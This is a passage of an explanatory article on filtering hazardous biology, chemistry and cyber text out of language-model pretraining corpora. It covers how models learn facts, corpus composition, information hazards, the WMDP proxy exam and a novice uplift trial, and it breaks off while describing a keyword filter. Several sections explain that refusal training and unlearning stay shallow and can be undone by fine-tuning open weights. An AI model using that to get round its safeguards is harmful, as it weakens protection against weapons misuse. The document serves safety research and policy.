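# Scientific papers in language-model pretraining data: whether they carry hazardous technical knowledge, and how corpora are filtered

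## How language models learn from text, and why some developers remove text before training

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, called its corpus. Most of a corpus comes from web pages, and developers usually add computer code, books and scientific papers. A few of those papers contain facts relevant to dangerous biology, chemistry or cyberattack, and a model that trains on them may learn those facts. Pretraining data filtering removes such text from the corpus before training starts. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into it, according to the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), though none has published much about its methods. Whether filtering can work depends on how a model learns facts.

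### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. These numbers start out random, so the model's predictions are worthless at first. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes facts into the model by hand, and the finished model contains no table of facts from which an engineer could simply delete a line.

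Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this process. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Toward the end of pretraining, many developers change the mix of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering, call this shorter stage annealing, in which the developer resets the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and raises the share of high-quality and specialized text. Others call it midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that this word has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining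 and the final stage. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe several annealing-style phases, some of which lengthen the text a model can take in at once. The text selected for annealing is often scientific, so a paper that made up a tiny share of the main corpus can have more influence on the model at this stage.

Post-training comes last and turns the base model into a product. The basic method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of text, such as a few thousand sample answers to users' questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they like and penalizing ones they don't.

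The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model family of that name used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, plus another 50 billion to adapt the smaller model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens for post-training. SmolLM3, another open model, used far more text in the middle of training, with 3.2 trillion tokens there and 8 trillion in the first stage. For both, post-training made up less than 1 percent of the text.

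### How a fact gets into the weights

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of half-trained versions of OLMo, an earlier model of the Olmo family, and inserted passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Anything the model learned about these things had to come from the inserted text. After each training step, the researchers measured ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences repeated the passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and the hardest required the model to combine several sentences from the passage.

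Each time the passage came up, ℓ jumped, and then it sank again as training moved on to other text. The researchers call the share of the gain that survives *retainability*:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here ℓ_before is the value before the model's first exposure to the passage, ℓ_peak is the peak just after the last exposure, and t is the number of training steps since that peak. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain is lost. Forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then progressively slower. Ten identical copies of a passage produced larger gains than ten paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and both ended at about the same level. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion.

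On this account, a model retains a fact when the fact reappears in training before the effect of the last exposure has faded, which would explain why models are bad at obscure facts. Results from finished models are consistent with this. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public, and sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the researchers could find an answer in the corpus's 97 million documents. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty answering documents as on questions with at most five. When the corpus contained the answer, one model with 1.9 billion parameters got 20 percent right on one set of questions and 11 percent on another. When the researchers found no answer in the corpus, it got about 1 percent right.

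That offers some support for the idea that removing text can keep a fact out of a model, but less than it seems to. Gu and colleagues didn't remove any text. They compared questions that happened to differ, and some of the unanswered ones are odd, such as one asking who won "last year's" women's college basketball title. *LMEnt* (2025), which also tracked facts through pretraining, reports that models recall frequent facts better, but its models also learned some facts that occurred ten times or fewer. A filter that misses a handful of documents may therefore fail to keep the knowledge out.

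### Knowledge with two uses

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves legitimate work and could also help someone cause harm. For example, waterworks use chlorine to kill germs in drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. What a plant's safety officer has to know about chlorine's effects on the lungs therefore also has a military history. Much of science is dual-use, and nobody proposes removing a subject as broad as chlorine from training data. The concern is with a narrower set of technical details about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

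The worry also became a practical one fairly recently. In 2025, several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes how hard it is to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back, even when a chatbot helps them. It also identifies training data as one source of the problem, giving the example that a model trained on virology papers might be better at assisting with potentially harmful biology.

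### Acting after training, or before it

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the finished model to decline harmful requests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add classifiers, which are programs that score each question and answer and block those that look dangerous. It can also watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

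Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer typically supplies a forget set of documents whose knowledge the model should lose and a retain set of documents whose knowledge it should keep. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity on forget-set documents while keeping its activity on retain-set documents steady.

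Researchers have found that these changes to the weights are shallow. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 conclusion by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that stay intact. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that unlearning has mostly obscured hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

In theory, removing hazardous text before training avoids the difficulty, because the model never learns the information that refusals would otherwise have to withhold. The developer filters the corpus, and usually the annealing mix as well, then trains on what is left. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that worked on the filtering study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model entirely ignorant of dangerous material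 is unlikely to be much help even if all its refusals have failed.

The disadvantage of filtering is that the developer must decide what to remove before pretraining, whereas it can redo refusal training on a finished model at any time. If a filter lets too much through, the developer finds out only after weeks or months of pretraining and may have to start again.

### Why open weights change the balance

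For a model that never leaves its developer's servers, shallow safeguards are a nuisance but not a disaster, because the developer can stack several of them and repair each as it fails. An open-weight model is different: anyone can download its parameters, run it and change it. (People often call such models open source, but most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves.)

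Releasing models for download has several benefits. Researchers can study the inside of the network, which much safety research requires. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt it even if they could never afford to train one from scratch. But the developer loses control over how the model is used. Whoever downloads it decides whether to run the classifiers that came with it, the developer no longer sees what people ask it, and fixes reach only the users who choose to install them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies already on private machines.

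Tse and colleagues therefore point out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer who withholds them can still release them later. The framework by Tse and colleagues is partly the work of staff at Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute made the same point in July 2026, writing that the options to control access or withdraw a model "are lost permanently" once the weights are released.

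Reliable protection for an open-weight model must therefore be built into its weights. Refusal training and unlearning do change the weights, but only shallowly. The remaining option is to choose what text the model trains on. Tse and colleagues stress that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned, and they name data curation as the leading candidate among the measures a developer can take before the weights exist.

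The question grows more pressing as open models improve. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a UK government institute's estimate that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in 2026, it cited dual-use risks, gave vetted security partners access first, and delayed publishing the full weights until it had finished its safety evaluations.

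### Where the argument could fail

Later training can teach a model what was left out of its pretraining, and EleutherAI claims only that its filtered models resist this, not that they are immune. The University of Oxford's news release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, goes further, quoting Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, to the effect that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. EleutherAI's wording is safer. There is some independent reason to expect resistance, since teaching a model a subject from nothing should take more training than strengthening partial knowledge of it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), which deals with clinical terminology, cites growing evidence that what a model stored in pretraining influences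 how it responds to fine-tuning.

A filtered model can also use information from a document included in its prompt. This is a limitation of filtering for open-weight models, but EleutherAI sees it as an advantage for closed ones, because a developer could keep dual-use material out of the weights and give the model access to it only for vetted users.

Filtering may also do damage. Whether a passage is harmful depends on who is reading it and why, which a program cannot determine by scoring the text. Filters make mistakes, web text comes in many languages, and careless removal lowers the quality of the corpus. Biologists have legitimate uses for much of what a cautious filter would remove.

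The most serious doubt about filtering is that researchers have not yet established which training texts lead to which capabilities, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's dangerous competence came mainly from its general grasp of science, and hardly at all from particular papers, removing the papers would sacrifice useful knowledge for very little safety. The case for filtering therefore depends on three questions of fact: whether scientific papers carry hazardous knowledge that a model would otherwise lack, whether a filter can find those papers among hundreds of millions of documents without also removing ordinary science, and whether a model trained without them actually lacks the knowledge and continues to lack it.

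## What web and scientific corpora contain

Developers add collections of papers to a corpus on purpose, and other papers arrive among the billions of web pages that make up most of the text. For open models, the share added on purpose is easy to look up and ranges from nothing to about a third of the main training text. The share that arrives with web pages is much harder to measure, and it matters just as much to anyone who wants to keep a particular finding out of a model.

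### How developers assemble a corpus

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation's public archive of web pages. Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, is one of the best documented recent examples. According to *Olmo 3*, the institute took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the readable text from each page's HTML.

Crude rules cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion by discarding spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and anything not in English. Two-thirds of those left were exact copies of other documents. One program then looked for near copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, and another deleted long passages that recurred across pages. About 9.7 billion documents remained, or 4 percent of the original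 number.

The institute then scored every document for quality, using a small classifier trained to tell "good" text from a random sample of web text. The good examples came from chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, so a high score means only that a page resembles this kind of writing. A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics.

In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of each topic and source the model will see. The institute trained many tiny models on different mixes, tested them, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mix. It then picked the mix with the best predicted scores, subject to limits on repetition. It dropped the lowest-scoring web pages and allowed the best to appear up to seven times. The chosen web mix contained far more science, math and software than the web does, as expected,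 because the institute had chosen its tests to favor science, medicine, math and code.

Web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the resulting 5.93 trillion tokens, and academic PDFs supplied 13.6 percent. The rest came from computer code (6.9 percent), web pages about math (2.6 percent), papers from the arXiv repository (0.86 percent), and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks (0.04 percent combined).

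### The scientific share of the open corpora

Earlier open corpora also listed papers as a separate source. The Pile combined 22 sources, including scholarly text, and copyright complaints later led to takedowns. *Dolma* (2024), the forerunner of Dolma 3, contained three trillion tokens from a web scrape, academic PDFs, code, Wikipedia and public-domain books.

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consist only of web pages, and both use classifiers to select the good ones. Dolma 3's classifier was patterned on DCLM's, while FineWeb-Edu's scores pages for educational value. Neither corpus adds papers as a separate source, so neither lists a share for scientific text. Any papers they contain came from the web crawl.

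In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) returned to using named collections, this time for legal reasons. They gathered public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two models, called Comma, on a cleaned and reweighted version. Four collections of papers and abstracts supplied 34.4 percent of Comma's main training mix. That share is high partly because the license rule excluded most of the web, while many scientists publish under open licenses.

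The newest corpora draw heavily on PDFs. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on Italian text, describes FinePDFs as the largest public corpus built entirely from PDFs, with 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens. FinePDFs is strong in legal, academic and technical writing, but that description doesn't separate papers from contracts and manuals. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports adding tens of millions of PDFs on science, medicine and other subjects because good specialized text is scarce on the open web.

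The company Reflection trained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the share of STEM text (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) at 23.9 percent. This category covers much more than papers, including ordinary web pages about science.

### Where the papers come from

PubMed Central is an archive of full-text biomedical papers run by the US National Institutes of Health. Kandpal and colleagues kept about 3.8 million of its papers whose licenses allowed it. The arXiv repository covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, with some quantitative biology. Dolma 3 includes arXiv as a separate source mainly because most of its authors upload the LaTeX source of their papers, which preserves formulas that a PDF reader would garble. Biologists post many of their preprints on a similar server, bioRxiv. Neither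 the Common Pile nor Dolma 3 lists bioRxiv separately, though its papers could still enter through broader collections.

The broadest of these collections is S2ORC, a corpus of abstracts and full papers that the Allen Institute built from Semantic Scholar, its search engine for academic literature. A program called Grobid converts each PDF into text with the title, sections and references marked. peS2o is a further cleaned version of S2ORC for pretraining. It leaves out papers that are too short, not in English, wrongly catalogued or full of scanning errors.

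The name peS2o refers to different collections, depending on the version and on what a developer takes from it. The midtraining pool for the earlier OLMo 2 models contained 58.6 billion tokens of peS2o from 38.8 million documents, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Kandpal and colleagues kept only full papers under open licenses, which left 6.3 million. About 2.4 million of those deal with medicine, 1.5 million with biology and 400,000 with chemistry, though a paper can count under several fields. This subset is therefore weighted toward the sciences relevant to hazardous biology.

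Abstracts and full texts should be counted separately. The Common Pile has abstracts for all of arXiv's roughly 2.5 million papers, because arXiv places no restrictions on their reuse, but full texts for only about 300,000. The abstracts take up 2.4 gigabytes and the full texts 19, so the average full text is more than sixty times as long. An abstract gives a paper's result, but the methods, which matter more to somebody trying to repeat the work, are in the body. A corpus can therefore include millions of papers, mostly as abstracts, and have very little laboratory detail.

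For Dolma 3, the institute replaced peS2o with the output of its own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and did not go behind paywalls. The crawler collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after filtering for language, duplicates, private information and pages full of tables or numbers. The institute calls these science PDFs, but academic websites also host many documents that aren't papers, so the 13.6 percent is best read as an upper limit on what papers contributed through this source.

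### Papers inside the general crawl

Pretraining data collected from the web includes some scientific papers even if the developer doesn't add any separately. Journals and archives publish many articles as ordinary web pages, which a pipeline that reads HTML can pick up. Such a pipeline generally skips PDFs.

In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) studied the 7.9 million PDFs in one 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl. At that time the crawler stored only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of any file. This limit truncated 23 percent of the PDFs, but these were the longer ones and held 63 percent of the text. Truncation usually makes a PDF unreadable, and two standard programs recovered only 1.4 and 11.4 percent of the text in the truncated files. Developers who used the archive as it was therefore lost more than half of the snapshot's PDF text. Common Crawl raised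 the limit to five mebibytes in March 2025, but Foppiano estimates that this would still truncate files holding 30 percent of the text. The FinePDFs developers tried to download the truncated files again from their original addresses and succeeded for 53.5 percent of them.

Foppiano counted PDFs of all kinds, so the closest figure to a count of papers is the share made with TeX, the typesetting system behind LaTeX, which is 1.7 percent of documents and 4.1 percent of text. Mathematicians and physicists routinely use TeX, but biologists often write in Microsoft Word, and this measure can't distinguish their papers from office memos. The figures therefore don't show the share of biology papers.

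### The corpus of the filtering study, in numbers

In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues used DCLM for the main stage of pretraining. They trained on about 500 billion tokens from 410 million web documents, or around 1,200 tokens per document, and added no collection of papers at this stage.

Annealing used another 50 billion tokens. Half came from DCLM pages new to the model. The next largest source was peS2o, with 11.45 billion tokens from 31 million documents, or 22.9 percent of the mix. Instruction-and-answer examples from the Flan collection made up 16.9 percent, Wikipedia 7.4 percent and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2.8 percent. Three tiny science datasets supplied the rest.

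peS2o made up only 2.1 percent of the text across both stages of training, but all of it came in the final eleventh, where it was nearly a quarter of the text.

The 31 million documents contain 11.45 billion tokens, an average of about 370 each, whereas the full papers in the Common Pile's version of peS2o average more than 5,000 words. Most of the documents must therefore be abstracts or short excerpts, so the model was trained on a very large number of papers but on little text from most of them. This affects how far the study's results apply to a developer who trains on millions of complete articles.

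The mix also isn't quite typical, because it contains a higher proportion of science than the OLMo 2 mix it was modeled on, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted an unfiltered model with enough biology knowledge for the effect of filtering to show, so they tuned the mix indirectly toward the biology exam they planned to use.

### Why papers may count for more than their share

The Olmo 3 team, citing two earlier studies, notes that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Whether developers favor papers at that point depends a good deal on what the main training stage already included.

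| Source | Text counted | Main stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | peS2o | none added | 22.9% |
| *Olmo 3* | academic PDFs and arXiv papers | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | papers and abstracts | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | all STEM text | 23.9% | 30% |

In two of the four cases, the share of papers fell. Olmo 3's late-stage data was mainly web pages and machine-written math, code and question-answer text, although 5 percent came from a new crawl focused on scientific and educational sites. For Comma, peer-reviewed books rose from 1.8 to 16 percent and partly replaced papers, so the total share of scholarly text hardly declined. Developers favor papers late in training when a model starts on web text alone, but not as a general rule.

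Quality scores are a second possible reason, and the evidence is again mixed. When the Olmo team scored its science-heavy crawl, 2.8 percent of the text passed a threshold that only 0.8 percent of the general web pool would have passed. By Reflection's figures for Beam, scientific pages were 6 percent of its English-language and technical web text before cleaning and 24 percent afterward, because the company kept a third of the scientific text and only 7 percent of the general English text.

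But Reflection got that result by setting scientific pages aside early and designing separate filters for them. When it tested standard rules, such as those that reject pages with odd symbols or unusual word lengths, on the technical web text it had decided to keep, they would have removed 80 to 88 percent of it. An ordinary pipeline may therefore discard a page full of formulas before it reaches the quality classifier. Biology papers, which are mostly prose, probably pass these rules more often, but neither report tests papers separately.

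The third reason is repetition, which Chang and colleagues found helps a model retain a fact. Much of this repetition is deliberate. Comma's one-trillion-token training run included peS2o six times, and its two-trillion-token run included it twelve times. Dolma 3 drew 50.8 billion training tokens from 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers, so the average paper appeared more than twice. Beam's STEM text also appeared about twice.

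For midtraining, Reflection also used language models to turn derivations from research papers into self-contained exercises, with the answers withheld, and to rewrite technical passages as tutorials and discussions. Its stated reason is that raw papers tend to skip intermediate steps, so models don't learn reasoning best from them. For filtering, this means material from one paper can enter the training data in several forms, some of which no longer look like a paper.

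Other people also restate findings in reviews, encyclopedia entries and news stories. Deduplication doesn't remove these restatements, because the wording differs. O'Brien and colleagues think it plausible that scientific documents are the most common source of the biology they wanted to remove, but note that it could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They didn't measure how often it does. They used a language model to review about 75,000 DCLM web documents that contained suspicious vocabulary, and it classified about 11 percent as unwanted. Some of those may be web copies of papers, so this is weak evidence about secondary sources, but it shows that excluding the paper collections would not have been enough.

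A model is more likely to retain a finding that ten other documents restate, but the original paper then matters less, since the model could learn the finding without it. Papers matter most for details that appear nowhere else, which a model is least likely to retain from a single exposure.

### What outsiders can find out

Anyone can download and search the training text of Olmo 3, Comma and the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Most developers of open-weight models release much less. Reflection gives Beam's mix by broad category and says that PDFs are a large fraction of the corpus, but it doesn't say how large or how many of the PDFs are papers. It bought part of its web data from companies it doesn't name. The JoyAI report lists the subjects of its PDFs but doesn't give their share of the training text.

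Companies that keep their weights private have little obligation to publish this kind of table. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their data. Kandpal and colleagues describe lawsuits that could bring damages in the billions, and note that using unlicensed text makes it hard for developers to share their data.

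Questioning a finished model can't reliably show whether it was trained on a particular paper. A model that gives a result from the paper may have learned it from the paper itself, the abstract, a review or a rewritten exercise, and tracing an answer back to training documents is still an open research problem. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer has paid for access to paywalled journals, which the Olmo crawler skipped. So although O'Brien and colleagues could publish the share of papers in the last stage of training, the same figure for a closed model is usually unknown outside the company.

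## Why certain papers are treated as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers who study filtering can't publish a test of the most dangerous knowledge, because the test would spread it. Instead, they use published papers on related subjects and assume that a method that keeps the contents of those papers out of a model would also keep out more dangerous knowledge. Biologists argued over a similar problem years before chatbots existed, when they had to decide whether a true and useful finding could be too dangerous to publish.

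### The older argument over publication

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The plainest case is a data hazard, which comes from specific details such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details. For example, merely knowing that a fission bomb is possible can be all the guidance a capable engineer needs. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can come from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, and pointing out the most promising ones shortens the search.

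Filtering mostly addresses data hazards, since general ideas appear in too many documents to remove. It can also create an attention hazard, because a list of everything a filter removed would direct people to hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out.

The best-known dispute of this kind began in late 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu awaiting publication in *Science* and *Nature*. In December it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* described this step as unprecedented. The board worried about terrorism. According to Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends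 Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it also feared that the details would draw more laboratories into the field and make an accident more likely.

In February 2012, 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva disagreed and favored full publication, according to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The scientists revised their manuscripts, and the board met again at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish one manuscript in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the other after some scientific clarifications. The government accepted this advice in April, according to The Scientist.

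The majority thought the revised manuscripts would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority judged one of the manuscripts to be "immediately and directly enabling" and expected the benefits to come slowly, because surveillance systems at the time could make little use of the data. The eighteen specialists disagreed about the danger even though they had all read the same text and questioned its authors. Filtering a corpus requires the same kind of judgment about millions of documents, with much less information.

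Both camps on the NSABB wanted a way to give sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need for them. No workable system existed, so the choice was between publishing a finding for everyone and withholding it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) used this case among others to argue that existing security measures in biology cope badly with hazardous information. They recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Filtering a training corpus can be seen as an attempt at this, because a virologist can still read a removed paper, but the model can't explain it to someone who would never have found or understood it.

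### An exam made of near misses

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts technical knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do. The highest would directly help someone build a weapon. The middle level, proxy knowledge, is expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but that the researchers judged safe to publish. Their exam, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), tests only proxy knowledge.

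The exam has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions about what the attacker might need to know along the way. Each question was supposed to concern a precursor, a neighbor or a component of something hazardous. A precursor is research a person would have to master before starting the dangerous work, a neighbor is a topic close to the sensitive area, and a component is one part of a larger whole, such as a single element of a piece of malware.

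Some of these relationships give better proxies than others. A model that lacks a precursor should do poorly on whatever builds on it, and someone who lacks one component of a weapon doesn't have a weapon. But a neighboring fact is only correlated with the dangerous one, and a model could easily have learned either without the other.

At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of each question, and the team removed any question that a specialist considered sensitive. Biology and chemistry raised the most concern, so two more specialists checked each question in those fields solely for sensitivity. Outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. The question writers favored offensive over defensive knowledge, because a model that forgot laboratory safety rules would be less useful but no safer.

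The questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, or roughly $55 each. O'Brien and colleagues apply the $200,000 figure to the accompanying document sets as well, and take it as a sign of how much expert labor such a collection requires.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. This suits research on filtering, where the aim is to produce a low score.

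### The papers behind the exam

The biology questions came largely from published papers, and the team included those papers in a forget set drawn from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 documents in the set, more than fifteen for every biology question, so it covers the exam's subjects as well as its answers. Their token counts imply an average of about 6,000 tokens per document, the length of a full article. Researchers must apply for access to the set, even though its contents come from the published literature.

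The forget set is paired with a retain set sampled from papers across general biology. Li and colleagues excluded everything in the forget set and any papers containing keywords for the exam's topics.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. The team's unlearning method worked better with Wikipedia text as the retain set, because training on material too similar to the forget set risked teaching the model what it had just lost. With the Wikipedia text, unlearning cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology exam from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a college biology test fell only from 65.3 to 64.6 percent, but its score on a virology test fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent because the method had removed introductory virology along with the proxy knowledge.

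Papers are included in a forget set because of their subject, even when a study describes them as "biothreat" text. Most of the people who would miss them are doing ordinary medical research.

### From a paper to a capability

Certain papers are treated as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they are thought to state precise facts that few other documents contain. The reasoning is that models learn these facts, and that the facts help people acquire some harmful ability. If so, a model that was not trained on the papers is less able to help anyone acquire that ability.

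O'Brien and colleagues developed part of this argument to explain why filtering works for biology but not for toxicity. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity is a propensity, which a model can display without any particular knowledge, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is considerably stronger for some parts of it than for others.

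Papers state precise facts, even in their abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that an expert could answer from memory but a layperson would struggle to answer without the abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

The claim that few other documents contain the same facts is much less certain, because O'Brien and colleagues also found unwanted biology on ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues also say that some areas of their biology exam consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can easily find through routine online sources. This helped make the questions safe to publish, but it also means that the proxy facts are probably more widespread than the truly sensitive ones, and therefore harder to filter out.

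Models learn much of what the exam covers. In 2024 GPT-4 answered 81.6 percent of the biology questions correctly and Yi-34B, an open-weight model, answered 76.3 percent, although a model can guess some answers from the options alone. Li and colleagues warn that these scores may reflect memorization, since the source papers were probably in the training data. Memorization is close to what one would expect if the argument is right, although it would be a flaw in an exam of scientific understanding. The models may also have learned the material from a source other than the paper itself.

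Experts have to judge whether the facts contribute to a harmful ability. The threat models behind the exam are careful, but nobody can check them by experiment. Critics often object that materials and equipment are the true obstacle. Li and colleagues answer that automation and outsourcing may lower those barriers, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around them.

A direct test of the conclusion would give one group of novices a filtered model and another an unfiltered one, and compare how far each group got. The trials so far have compared people who have an ordinary model with people who have only the internet or, in one case, two groups with different models. These trials can't measure a filter's effect, but they give some idea of how much help a filter could remove.

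### Whether written help becomes laboratory skill

Someone can know a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry it out. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practicing and seldom write down, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. If lack of this knowledge is what stops novices, removing papers from a corpus does not address the obstacle, because papers rarely contain it.

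Studies of the question measure *uplift*, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave them all a four-hour lesson in using language models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.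 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent.

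So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. More people with AI than without it also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

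## How a document filter works, step by step

A developer that wants to keep hazardous technical text out of a model's training data has to find it first. The main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered contained 410 million web documents. Someone reading one document a minute, day and night, would need almost 800 years to finish. The filter took only about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because it never examined most of the documents closely.

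The filter combines a keyword list with a classifier. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about professional bread baking, and the corpus contains a newspaper article about a retiring village baker.

### Drawing up the keyword list

The researchers started from papers that experts had already sorted into the WMDP exam's forget set and its retain set of ordinary biology. They held some papers back for testing and built the list from 15,231 papers in the forget set. (The main text of their paper gives the full 24,453 as the source, but the more detailed appendix gives the smaller number. The difference matters, because a list built from all the papers would do misleadingly well in a test on some of them.)

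Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, generated the list in two passes. It first extracted scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text. It then checked each term in isolation and kept only those relevant to biological risk. If the topic were bread instead, the first pass might produce "poolish" (a wet starter dough), "banneton" (a basket for rising loaves) and "hygrometer", and the second would drop "hygrometer".

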